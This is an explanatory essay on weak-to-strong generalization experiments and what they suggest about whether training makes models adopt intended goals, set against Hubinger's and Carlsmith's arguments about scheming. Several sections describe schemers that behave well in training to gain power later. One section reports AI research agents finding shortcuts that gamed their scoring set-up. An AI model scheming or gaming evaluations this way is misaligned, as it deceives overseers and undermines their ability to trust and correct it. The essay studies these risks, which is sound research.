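# Weak-to-strong generalization as evidence that capable models adopt concepts they already hold

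## The experiment and why it bears on what goals a model learns

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a capable model trained on a less capable model's answers often becomes more accurate than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, named the phenomenon and devised the experiment that later work has adopted. They worked at OpenAI and designed the experiment as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems much more capable than themselves, a problem nobody could yet study directly. The finding also bears on what goals a model learns. If a model already understands what its trainers want, a little training with rough instructions may be enough to make it act on that understanding. Or it may need a great deal of training, in which case a model could understand the intended goal and still pursue another.

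A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Predicting text about chemistry or court cases takes some knowledge of chemistry and court cases, and of the people who write about them. The knowledge a model picks up this way is its *world model*. A pretrained model continues text and does not readily follow instructions, so to make it a useful assistant, developers add fine-tuning, a much shorter stage in which they train it on examples of the behaviour they want. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should give. The input might be a science question with a proposed answer, and the label "correct" or "incorrect". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its outputs, so that its answers match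 the labels more closely.

The labels usually come from people, directly or indirectly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, human raters compare a model's answers and training reinforces the kind they prefer. Burns and colleagues accept that this works very well as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. They are concerned about an assistant that writes, say, a million lines of complicated code, which no reviewer could reliably check for safety or faithfulness to the request. The reviewer would then be a *weak supervisor*, a person or model that is less capable than the model in training and whose labels are sometimes wrong.

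### Three training runs

Burns and colleagues study this situation without superhuman models by putting a small model in the reviewer's place. They take a task whose correct answers they know and do three training runs on it.

Burns and colleagues first make the weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small pretrained model on correct labels. They then have it answer questions it did not see in training and use its answers, mistakes included, as the weak labels. Because the model has learned the task about as well as its size allows, its mistakes depend on the question. Burns and colleagues regard such mistakes as much harder to correct for than errors scattered evenly over the data.

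Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the *strong student*, on the weak labels. Many of those labels were right, but nothing in the data marked which ones. Training the student only to match the weak labels is called *naive fine-tuning*. The researchers also tried several variants designed to keep the student from learning the supervisor's errors.

For comparison, Burns and colleagues fine-tune a second copy of the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*, which they take to represent "everything the strong model knows" about the task. The ceiling is usually below 100 per cent, so a student that gets some questions wrong may still have done as well as could be expected.

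The original experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. There were three kinds of task. The first used 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the experimenters recast as yes-or-no questions. The second was solving chess puzzles, where the model had to give the best first move. The third was reward modelling, the part of RLHF in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers a human rater preferred. The design does not depend on these particular models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project at the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, both from the openly available Qwen series, and had them judge chat answers,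 mathematics and code.

The set-up needs no human participants and works with any pair of models, so experiments are quick. The experimenters also have the correct answers, which the supervisor of a superhuman model would lack. They need them to train the weak supervisor, find the ceiling and score the student. Burns and colleagues disclose that they checked results against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, which could make those methods look better than they are. As a safeguard, they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

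### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The supervisor answers 700 correctly, the strong model trained on correct labels answers 900 correctly, and the student trained on the supervisor's labels answers 800 correctly. The PGR is (800 − 700) / (900 − 700) = 0.5, so the student closed half the gap between its supervisor and the strong model trained on correct labels. A student that gave the supervisor's answer to every question would repeat all 300 of its errors and have a PGR of 0. A student that answered 900 correctly would have a PGR of 1. PGR can also exceed 1, and it is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

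PGR is a ratio, so it becomes unstable when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling. If they were 78 and 80 per cent, one percentage point of student accuracy would change the PGR by 0.5. PGR also measures only the net gain. The invented student with 800 correct answers might have corrected 130 of the supervisor's 300 errors and given wrong answers to 30 questions that the supervisor got right. It would then have repeated 170 of the supervisor's mistakes, which the PGR of 0.5 does not show. Burns and colleagues therefore also measure how often the student and supervisor agree, and look separately at the questions the supervisor gets wrong.

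### Two rules that fit the same labels

It is somewhat surprising that a student ever beats its supervisor under naive fine-tuning, because it is trained to match the supervisor's labels. Suppose the invented supervisor's labels on the student's training questions are also right 70 per cent of the time. The student could learn the *intended concept*, which is what the experimenters mean the labels to express, here whether an answer is correct. If it followed this rule perfectly, it would match 700 labels out of every 1,000. It could instead learn *supervisor imitation*, which means predicting what the supervisor would say, errors included. Perfect imitation would match all 1,000. The two rules differ only where the supervisor is wrong, and there the training rewards imitation. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, naive fine-tuning should end in perfect imitation and a PGR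 of 0.

The same difficulty appears in earlier theoretical work. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show if it takes a given series of actions, and sometimes it may predict a picture of a safe diamond only because it expects someone to tamper with the camera. To find out whether the diamond is really there, its owners train an extra component, the reporter, on questions that people have answered after watching the video. One possible reporter, the direct translator, translates what the system has worked out about the room into terms that people use. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer, so it will call the diamond safe whenever the video would fool a person.

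If the people who wrote the training answers never made a mistake, both reporters would fit the data equally well, so the data could not determine which one training produces. If they made any mistakes, the human simulator would fit better because it would copy the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues present this as a possible case in which a training method fails, and do not estimate how often real models would behave this way. Weak-to-strong experiments provide some relevant evidence because their labels contain many mistakes, so imitating the supervisor fits the labels better. Yet strong students usually outperform their supervisors, by amounts that vary widely across tasks.

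Something besides the fit to the labels must then affect what the student learns. In practice, the data are finite and training is short, so the result can also depend on *inductive bias*, which is whatever besides the data leads training to one solution over another. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretraining supplies a helpful bias. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked for, so the supervisor only has to draw that knowledge out. The central question in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, is therefore whether the student will follow the supervisor's "underlying intent" or copy its errors.

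Later researchers have often assumed the favourable answer. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), work in the area typically assumes that strong models already represent the relevant tasks well and that a weak supervisor merely elicits what they know. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), which studies mathematically how the gain could arise, likewise assumes that the strong model has prior knowledge of the features that matter for the task. This is a reasonable way to work out what would follow if the assumption were true, but such work cannot count as evidence for it.

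### The connection to scheming

Inductive bias is also central to an argument about *scheming*. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines schemers as models that try to do well in training specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. A schemer and a model with the intended goal may behave identically in training, so one cannot tell from that behaviour which of the two training has produced. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that one should expect the schemer, partly because it can be simpler. He divides a model into a world model, a procedure for working out how to achieve things, and a goal. Any model that performs well on demanding tasks needs much the same world model and procedure, so the main difference in complexity is the goal. A model with the intended goal has to contain some specification of it,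 which grows with the complexity of what the trainers want. A schemer can have the simplest long-term goal available, such as accumulating paperclips, because a very wide range of long-term goals would give it a reason to behave well until it has power. Hubinger concludes that if training favours simple solutions, it will favour schemers when the task is sufficiently complicated.

Carlsmith replies that a schemer must understand the intended goal too, or it could not convincingly act as if it had that goal. The concept is then in the world model either way, and training only has to *point* at it, which means making a concept the model already has govern its behaviour. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty in Japanese aesthetics. *Wabi-sabi* is plausibly the more complex idea, but not obviously harder to pursue once someone has learned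 both. Carlsmith thinks pointing at the intended goal probably adds very little difficulty, though he is quite uncertain. Hubinger also discusses models that work by pointing, and thinks that getting the pointer exactly right could be difficult. A weak-to-strong experiment is in effect an attempt to point at a concept with faulty labels. If the student adopts the intended concept even though imitating its weak supervisor would fit the labels better, that is some reason to believe that pointing is easy and does not require a perfect specification. However, it takes many further steps to draw conclusions about goals from results about labels. Burns and colleagues say their plan for using the technique relies on unproven assumptions, including that pretrained models are not already deceptive and that the concepts people care about come naturally enough to a model for training to elicit them.

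Whether the experiment supports Carlsmith's reply depends on what the student has learned when it beats its supervisor, and a positive PGR is compatible with three explanations. First, the labels may pick out a concept the strong model already holds, and fine-tuning may make this concept govern the model's answers. Second, training may push the student towards a model of the supervisor, so that the student does better only to the extent that the imitation is incomplete. Third, the student may average out the supervisor's errors that follow no pattern it can predict, much as a line through scattered points can lie closer to the truth than the points do. In that case, the student could become more accurate without having had the concept beforehand.

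## How much of the gap strong students recover

Burns and colleagues found a positive PGR in almost every combination of models and tasks they tried. Naive fine-tuning worked fairly well on the language datasets. On chess puzzles it worked well only when the two models were close in size, and on reward modelling the PGR was usually about 0.1.

### Language tasks and chess

Each language dataset had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so a model that guessed would be right half the time. The weak labels were probabilities, so if the supervisor gave a proposed answer a 70 per cent chance of being correct, the student trained to match that figure. Burns and colleagues made two passes over the data and used agreement with the weak labels on a separate set of questions to decide when to stop. This stopping rule requires no correct labels, so the supervisor of a superhuman model could use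 it too.

Even with the smallest supervisors and much larger students, the median PGR across the datasets was above 0.2. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and for the largest students it was often above 0.5. Larger models also do better when trained on correct labels, so the larger students closed a larger share of a wider gap. Larger models should also be better able to imitate their supervisors exactly, which alone might have led one to expect PGR to fall.

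On chess puzzles, the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the student grew, for any given supervisor. The models received each puzzle as the list of moves that led to the position. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions, and the student then trained on the supervisor's most likely move for each of another 50,000. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size.

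The chess models had seen many games in pretraining, so they could solve some puzzles before any fine-tuning. In some cases, fine-tuning with a much weaker supervisor left the student solving fewer puzzles than before. PGR does not account for the student's starting performance, so it can be positive even when fine-tuning has made the student worse.

This result does not fit well with the view that weak labels only bring out what a model knows, since here they seem to have made some models worse at what they could already do. However, it is unclear how much of this was due to chess itself. The chess labels were single moves that did not show how unsure the supervisor was, and the students trained for five passes over the data with no early stopping. Any of these differences from the language experiments could have made the students more likely to learn the supervisor's errors. The pretraining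 games also recorded the moves people played, which are not always the best ones, so the models may have known likely moves better than good ones.

### The confidence loss

Training works by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how far a model's answers are from their targets. Because naive fine-tuning penalizes every disagreement with the supervisor, Burns and colleagues added a second term to the loss, meant to let the student disagree when it had good reason to:

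L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes" on question x, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability. CE is cross-entropy, a standard loss that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The new target, f̂_t(x), is the student's own prediction rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's own prediction counts. Burns and colleagues raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns mainly from the weak labels at first, and its own predictions count for more once it has begun to learn the task.

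The two terms are equivalent to a single target that mixes the supervisor's label with the student's rounded prediction, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.7 probability of being correct and the student gives it 0.2. Under naive fine-tuning the target is 0.7, so training moves the student's prediction far towards the supervisor's. Under the confidence loss, the student's prediction rounds to 0 if the threshold is above 0.2. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so training moves the student's prediction slightly further from the supervisor's. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.35, and the student's prediction still moves towards the supervisor's, but much less than under naive fine-tuning.

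The confidence loss helped most when the gap between the models was widest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On many datasets the student almost reached its ceiling. Burns and colleagues also found that students trained with this loss copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which fits the reasoning behind the method.

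The added term contains no information about which answers are correct. It makes the student more confident in the answers it already favours, and would reinforce wrong answers as readily as right ones. The large gain therefore suggests that, on these tasks, the largest models favoured the right answers after only a little training on poor labels. This is some of the better evidence that the labels select a concept the model already has, although it does not establish how the model came to favour those answers.

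The threshold t does give the student one piece of outside information. Burns and colleagues reset t for every batch so that exactly half the examples counted as "yes", which effectively builds in the assumption that the two answers are equally common. This usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few settings. For data with unequal classes, researchers would have to estimate the proportions from the weak labels. Balancing is also practical only for tasks with few possible answers, which rules out most uses of language models.

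The confidence loss was slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for smaller students. It also did little good, or some harm, when the two models were close in size and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. Most of the other techniques that Burns and colleagues tried did not help reliably. They found no clear improvement from stronger regularization (constraints that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely), losses designed for noisy labels, or updates that change the model only in limited ways. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when about 60 per cent of the labels were correct, but not at 70 to 80 per cent. These were preliminary trials without careful tuning, so they do not rule the techniques out.

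### Training through intermediate sizes

Burns and colleagues had more success on chess when they divided one large step into several small ones, a method they call *bootstrapping*. A small model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Each of their chains had two intermediate models, and they used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles at every step.

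Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the larger students. Accuracy kept rising as the gap between the models widened, whereas it had levelled off under direct training. The first supervisor was still the only model trained on correct solutions, so the extra accuracy must have come from what the intermediate and final models had learned in pretraining, together with the additional unsolved puzzles. The largest students were therefore probably capable of doing better than they did under direct training.

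Bootstrapping relies on each small step working well, as it did in chess. On the language tasks, the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was less reason to divide the step into smaller ones. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on these tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues conclude that this simple form of bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

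### Replications with open models

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models. The student, Llama 3 8B, had eight billion parameters, and the supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B, had half a billion. EleutherAI used OpenAI's 22 datasets, a second version of one of them and two new ones. On four of these 25, all the models scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the remaining 21.

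EleutherAI's result on 21 datasets is good evidence that the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models. The two groups' values are not directly comparable, because EleutherAI scored its models by how well they ranked "yes" cases above "no" cases rather than by accuracy. EleutherAI's standard training also included the confidence loss, so its result is not strictly a test of naive fine-tuning, though separate runs showed no convincing difference between the two methods.

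The confidence loss did better than naive fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, which EleutherAI considers weak evidence. A one-sided t-test on the differences gave p = 0.135, meaning a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in seven if the loss had no effect on average. A Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to a few extreme datasets, gave p = 0.079. EleutherAI estimates that its models fall in the size range where OpenAI also saw little benefit, so the two results do not conflict.

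EleutherAI also tried methods that relied more on what the student already represented. In one experiment, the student relabelled its own training questions, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI expected that many rounds would lead to whatever rule was easiest for the student to learn, even if it was unrelated to the task. In other experiments, it trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on the weak labels. It used the probes to answer test questions, discard doubtful labels and write new ones. All three uses did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training, although the probes beat the student on a few datasets.

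EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If that is right, students fall short of the ceiling because the ceiling model learned something new from correct labels, and the ceiling overstates what the model knew beforehand. The failure of a few methods is thin evidence for this, and EleutherAI warns that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

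The instability of PGR when the gap is narrow shows up in a later test with newer models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B supervised Llama-3.1-8B on text classification, both with and without a shift in the kind of data. The results are averages over three runs:

| Training | Accuracy, no shift (%) | PGR | Accuracy, with shift (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
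| Weak supervisor | 69.74 | 0 | 68.17 | 0 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 70.23 | 0.31 | 68.60 | 0.11 |
| Confidence loss | 70.02 | 0.17 | 68.19 | 0.01 |
| Bootstrapping | 70.06 | 0.20 | 68.59 | 0.11 |
| RAVEN (three supervisors) | 70.44 | 0.44 | 71.14 | 0.75 |
| Strong ceiling | 71.33 | 1 | 72.15 | 1 |

With naive fine-tuning, the student gained about half a percentage point over its supervisor both with and without the shift. PGR was about three times as high without the shift, almost entirely because the gap was smaller, at 1.6 points rather than 4.0. Another method had a PGR of about −2.2 without the shift, although its accuracy was only 3.5 points below the supervisor's. The confidence loss and bootstrapping did no better than naive fine-tuning. RAVEN's gain under the shift, about three points, is large enough to take seriously. Having three supervisors does not by itself explain that gain,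 since a simpler combination of three reached a PGR of only 0.07.

Other studies test tasks in which the student writes a full answer. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the supervisor and student were closer in size, which resembles the chess result. It also attributes larger improvements to larger students, because supervision from a 3-billion-parameter model improved a 7-billion one more than supervision from a 1.5-billion model improved a 3-billion one. That comparison changes the supervisor as well as the student, so it does not isolate the effect of student size.

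The gains in mathematical reasoning can be large. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason step by step. The student then performed far better than its teacher, and far better than it had before this training. The study uses its own measure of relative gain, so the result is not comparable with a PGR. A worked solution also contains much more information than a label, so the student may have learned a useful way of setting out its reasoning and then applied it more skillfully than its teacher.

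*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tests newer models, with Qwen3-4B-Base as the teacher and Qwen3-8B-Base as the student. The proposed method reached high performance much earlier in training than the alternatives on four mathematics benchmarks, and it gave the strongest results on three other sets of reasoning problems. The experiments used base models because changes in answer length might partly explain the results from the instruction-tuned versions, and this problem was less pronounced in the base models.

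Students also outperformed their supervisors at reward modelling in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), but only after enough pretraining. The students had about seven billion parameters and the supervisors had one billion.

### AI agents that search for better methods

Wen and colleagues had nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, search for better methods. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their main task was reward modelling on pairs of chat answers. They had no access to correct labels, so they sent a student's predictions to a server, which returned the PGR.

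Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

Several of the successful methods relied heavily on the strong model's own judgement. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the model's internal activity for a pattern that behaved consistently when the two answers were swapped, as a true preference should. It then gave more weight to training examples where this pattern agreed with the weak label. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how often the supervisor erred on different kinds of example and combined this with the untrained strong model's predictions to calculate how likely each label was to be right. A simpler method, with a PGR of 0.68, started with the half of the labels that the supervisor was most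 confident about and added the rest later.

These results suggest that the strong model and the weak labels together contained most of what was needed to predict the preferences. They are much weaker evidence about what ordinary training selects. On the same task, a set of methods that included training directly on the weak labels recovered at most 0.23 of the gap, even after a week of tuning.

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting their settings but not their design. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding result was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. Wen and colleagues attributed the decline to its reliance on the untrained student's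 own predictions, which were much poorer for code.

The unreliable-witness method was less successful on a production model. Wen and colleagues adapted it to Claude Sonnet 4 and a different set of chat preferences, and found an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The model's untrained preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw those preferences out, since they tried only one simple form of question. But they also acknowledge that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the specific models and data the agents used to develop them.

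The figure of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of how well the method works. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect choosing methods by their test scores. In one extreme case, an agent tried many random starting points, kept the best and built on it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes a later search for remedies to known faults in models' behaviour, notes that the best of roughly 150 scored methods will look better than it is because the evaluations are noisy. The transfer to mathematics is therefore more persuasive than the original score.

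### What a high PGR leaves open

Some of the agents' other ideas raised PGR without relying on the supervisor. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, and told the student always to choose it. On the coding task, agents worked out which groups of solutions came from the same model and which groups were more often right. Anthropic detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up, but Wen and colleagues report that such shortcuts also worked on the harder problems they had set aside to test generalization. A high PGR on unfamiliar questions therefore does not guarantee that the student has learned the intended concept.

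A student can also improve without any such shortcut and without knowing more about the task than its supervisor. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study this mathematically for students that can represent only certain patterns in the labels. Such a student reproduces the part of the supervisor's error that fits those patterns and filters out the rest. If one measures error as an average square, then

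supervisor's error − student's error = filtered error − A

where A is the error the student would make even after training on correct labels. In one of their examples, the supervisor's error is 5 in two different situations. When the largest part of that error lies outside what the student can represent, the student's error is 3. When it lies inside, the student's error is 6, and the student does worse than its supervisor.

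The analysis covers linear learners, such as a simple classifier on top of a model whose parameters stay fixed. It shows that such a student can improve on its supervisor because of what it cannot learn, but not that language models do so when fine-tuning changes all their parameters. What a pretrained student can easily represent depends partly on the concepts it acquired in pretraining, so PGR alone could not show whether the student improved through this kind of filtering or by selecting a concept it already held.

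## The view that the intended concept is cheap to select

Teaching a model a new concept takes more information than telling it which of its existing concepts to use. A supervisor who had to teach a model what makes code secure would need enough accurate labels to convey the whole subject. If the model already understands security, the labels only have to indicate that the trainers are asking about security. Burns and colleagues therefore hope that a weak supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows" about, for example, whether a statement is true or whether an action puts people at risk.

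They also suggest properties of the intended answers that researchers might be able to check without knowing the correct labels. The answers should differ from the supervisor's where the supervisor is wrong, and they should be consistent with one another. The underlying concept should also be natural to the model, so that fine-tuning does not have to change the model much. If few of the rules a model could learn have all these properties, even poor labels might be enough to choose among those few. This is an intuition about why the method might work, and it depends on the model extending a concept such as honesty to unfamiliar cases in a way people would endorse, which Burns and colleagues list as an assumption.

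The debate about scheming includes a more precise version of this idea, about how much harder it is to make a model pursue a complex goal than a simple one when the model already understands both.

### Hubinger's pointer picture

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes how a concept in a model's world model might become its goal, using the example of a model that learns to collect gold coins in a video game. Early in training, the model relies on proxies, rough stand-ins for the objective, such as a faulty coin detector or a habit of moving right because the coin is usually there. Meanwhile, its world model improves until it captures what the trainers want better than the proxies do. Gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, can then improve performance by replacing the proxies with a *pointer*. The pointer connects the relevant part of the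 world model to the choice of actions, so the model does not need a second copy of the concept.

Hubinger thinks this is more likely than training perfecting the proxies themselves. Improving a proxy soon brings little benefit, and developers use far more computing power on pretraining, which mostly teaches the model about the world, than on fine-tuning. He therefore expects the model's understanding to improve faster than its proxies. People who take the favourable view of weak-to-strong generalization assume the same.

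However, Hubinger doubts that the pointer will easily end up pointing to the right thing. "Whatever this person says" and "whatever the head of the company says" may refer to the same instructions in nearly all of training but to different ones later. He compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but may be a human. Whenever the pointer is slightly wrong, the model does worse on the examples that expose the mistake, and gradient descent has to correct it. He expects this to be a long process if the goal is complex.

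Hubinger argues that gradient descent can more easily keep the coin detector and extend the model's goal from coins in the current game to coins at any time in the future. If the model understands that it is in training, this goal gives it a reason to do what the trainers want, because it can collect more coins later if it survives training unchanged. It will use everything it knows about the trainers' wishes, so its performance immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows, without gradient descent ever having to get a pointer to those wishes exactly right.

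In *Sticky goals* (2022), which proposes experiments on this question, Hubinger says it is unclear which of the two changes gradient descent would make. But he thinks the pointer becomes harder to create as the training objective becomes more complex, while turning a proxy into a long-term goal remains about as hard. He concludes that training models on increasingly complex goals would eventually favor scheming.

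That argument is about the path training takes. Hubinger also argues that schemers can have simpler goals. This second argument is about how the finished models compare, and Carlsmith's estimates apply to it.

### Carlsmith's two estimates

Carlsmith mostly measures the complexity of a goal by the number of parameters a model uses to encode it. The main alternative is the length of the shortest program that would do the same thing, but that length depends on the programming language. Counting parameters also helps explain why training might favour simple goals, since a goal that takes fewer parameters leaves more for other work that improves the model's performance.

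His first estimate puts a limit on what a concept such as honesty could cost. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts of about this complexity, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts:

(0.01 × 10¹²) / 10⁴ = 10⁶ parameters per concept

If the simplest scheming goal took just one parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers this estimate quite conservative. The calculation gives an average, so a particular concept could need more parameters, but it would have to need a thousand times the average to take up a tenth of a per cent of the model.

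A schemer also needs the concept of honesty, so it would not save even the parameters that represent it. An honest model would need extra parameters only to make honesty a goal. Carlsmith thinks this addition is probably extremely small, since gradient descent may be able to reuse many of the parameters that already represent honesty.

A complex concept might still be harder to point at than a simple one. Carlsmith illustrates this by imagining the world model as a database in which simpler concepts have lower addresses. Pleasure might be at address 15 and *wabi-sabi* at address 125,355. In binary, these addresses have 4 and 17 digits, so pointing at *wabi-sabi* would take 13 more bits. Nobody has shown that models store concepts this way, and Carlsmith warns against relying much on the picture.

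Carlsmith's second estimate limits how large such differences could be. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could become goals. Each could have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient system of addresses needs at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, pointing at a goal of average difficulty takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at the easiest one, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model. The estimate assumes that the simplest suitable goal for a non-schemer is about as hard to point at as the average goal, and Carlsmith expects the details to be difficult to work out.

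Schemers keep some advantage on this account, because training could use whichever scheming goal is easiest to point to. If the intended goal were at address 12,634 and a suitable scheming goal were somewhere in the first 100, pointing to the scheming goal would take at most 7 bits and pointing to the intended goal would take 14. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best version of the simplicity argument. He accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but thinks the difference may be quite small. Hubinger acknowledges that schemers also need more computation, because they have to work out that pleasing the trainers serves their real goal before they can start the task.

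### Whether a few bits could matter

Fifty parameters are a negligible share of a model's capacity, but simplicity could affect training in another way. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to assume that training is more likely to produce simpler models. In the usual mathematical form of this assumption, each additional bit of complexity halves the probability. A difference of 7 bits would then make the simpler goal 128 times as likely, and 50 bits would make it about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Carlsmith does not take this assumption for granted. His estimate is a good answer to the claim that training favors simple goals because they save space, but not to the claim that each extra bit makes a goal less likely.

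There is some evidence that simple solutions are more probable. Carlsmith mentions a result called the Levin bound:

p(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

Here p(f) is the probability that randomly chosen parameters will make a network compute the function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and c is a constant that does not depend on f. The bound limits how common complex functions can be. Carlsmith suspects that the bound may be nearly trivial, because a similar statement seems to hold for any way of choosing the parameters. He gives more weight to experiments in which randomly chosen networks did tend to compute simpler functions. Hubinger cites related work in which gradient descent arrived at particular solutions about as often as choosing parameters at random and keeping only the networks that fit the data. But these results are about the whole function a network computes, so they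 do not establish how much less likely a goal becomes when pointing to it inside a large pretrained model takes one more bit.

A very strong preference for simplicity would also make scheming less attractive. A schemer behaves well in training partly so that its goal will survive. If training keeps pushing every goal towards the simplest one available, a model with a more complicated goal will lose it anyway and, as Carlsmith points out, may have no incentive to start scheming.

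It is also uncertain whether the model's parameters store the intended concept at all. In the comments on *Sticky goals*, a reader objected that a schemer also needs a pointer to the trainers' objective. Hubinger answered that a schemer can construct one while it is running, whereas the aligned model he has in mind needs one fixed in its parameters. The reader replied that an aligned model could do the same construction and take the result as its goal. After talking with Hubinger, the reader agreed with him for the case where training selects only for simplicity and the stored world model is very simple, perhaps little more than a model of physics. Such a model would have to work out everything it knows about people afresh each time, and would have no stored concept of the objective to point at. Present language models do not seem to be like this. They learn a great deal about people from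 text before fine-tuning begins, so Carlsmith's argument fits them better.

### Belrose and Pope's case against scheming goals

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the argument that, because so many goals could lead to scheming, training is likely to produce a schemer. They construct a parallel argument with a false conclusion, about a neural network learning to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, so the functions that get the examples right and nearly everything else wrong vastly outnumber the functions that add correctly. If counting functions were a good way to predict what networks learn, trained networks would almost always fail on new problems, but they learn to solve many of them. Larger networks can represent even more of the bad functions, yet they usually generalize better.

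Training can also reach networks that generalize badly. Belrose and Pope describe experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and no better than chance on new data. These networks usually had parameters close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that deep learning has a strong bias towards networks that "generalize the way humans want". They estimate the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Carlsmith had estimated about 25 per cent for a model that is somewhat better than human-level, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has gone through pretraining and RLHF on long, varied real-world tasks.

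Carlsmith replies in a comment on their essay that successful generalization is evidence against scheming only if its cause also makes scheming less likely. If networks generalize well because training favours simple functions, it still matters whether schemers have simpler goals. If they generalize well because they behave similarly on old and new data, a schemer may do that too, since it pursues the same goal throughout. This seems right for ordinary tests, where a schemer and a model with the intended goal would both give good answers. In the same comment, Carlsmith says he also finds simplicity arguments for scheming weak, but his reason is that scheming requires extra reasoning, which he thinks matters more than the simplicity of the goals it allows.

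Belrose and Pope also give more direct reasons for thinking that training disfavours schemers. For example, neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could now succeed. Belrose and Pope only sketch these reasons, and Carlsmith says that good evidence of this kind would matter more than the dispute about counting.

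Belrose and Pope's other main objection is to the idea that a model has a separate "slot" for its goal, whose contents one could change without changing the rest of the model. They argue that this design would be inefficient, because the model would have to keep knowledge that is useful only for goals it does not have, and it could not specialize in the task it performs. Training a whole network for one task generally works better than building it from separately trained parts. They think it more likely that a model learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and that its "goal" is a description people give of the resulting behaviour.

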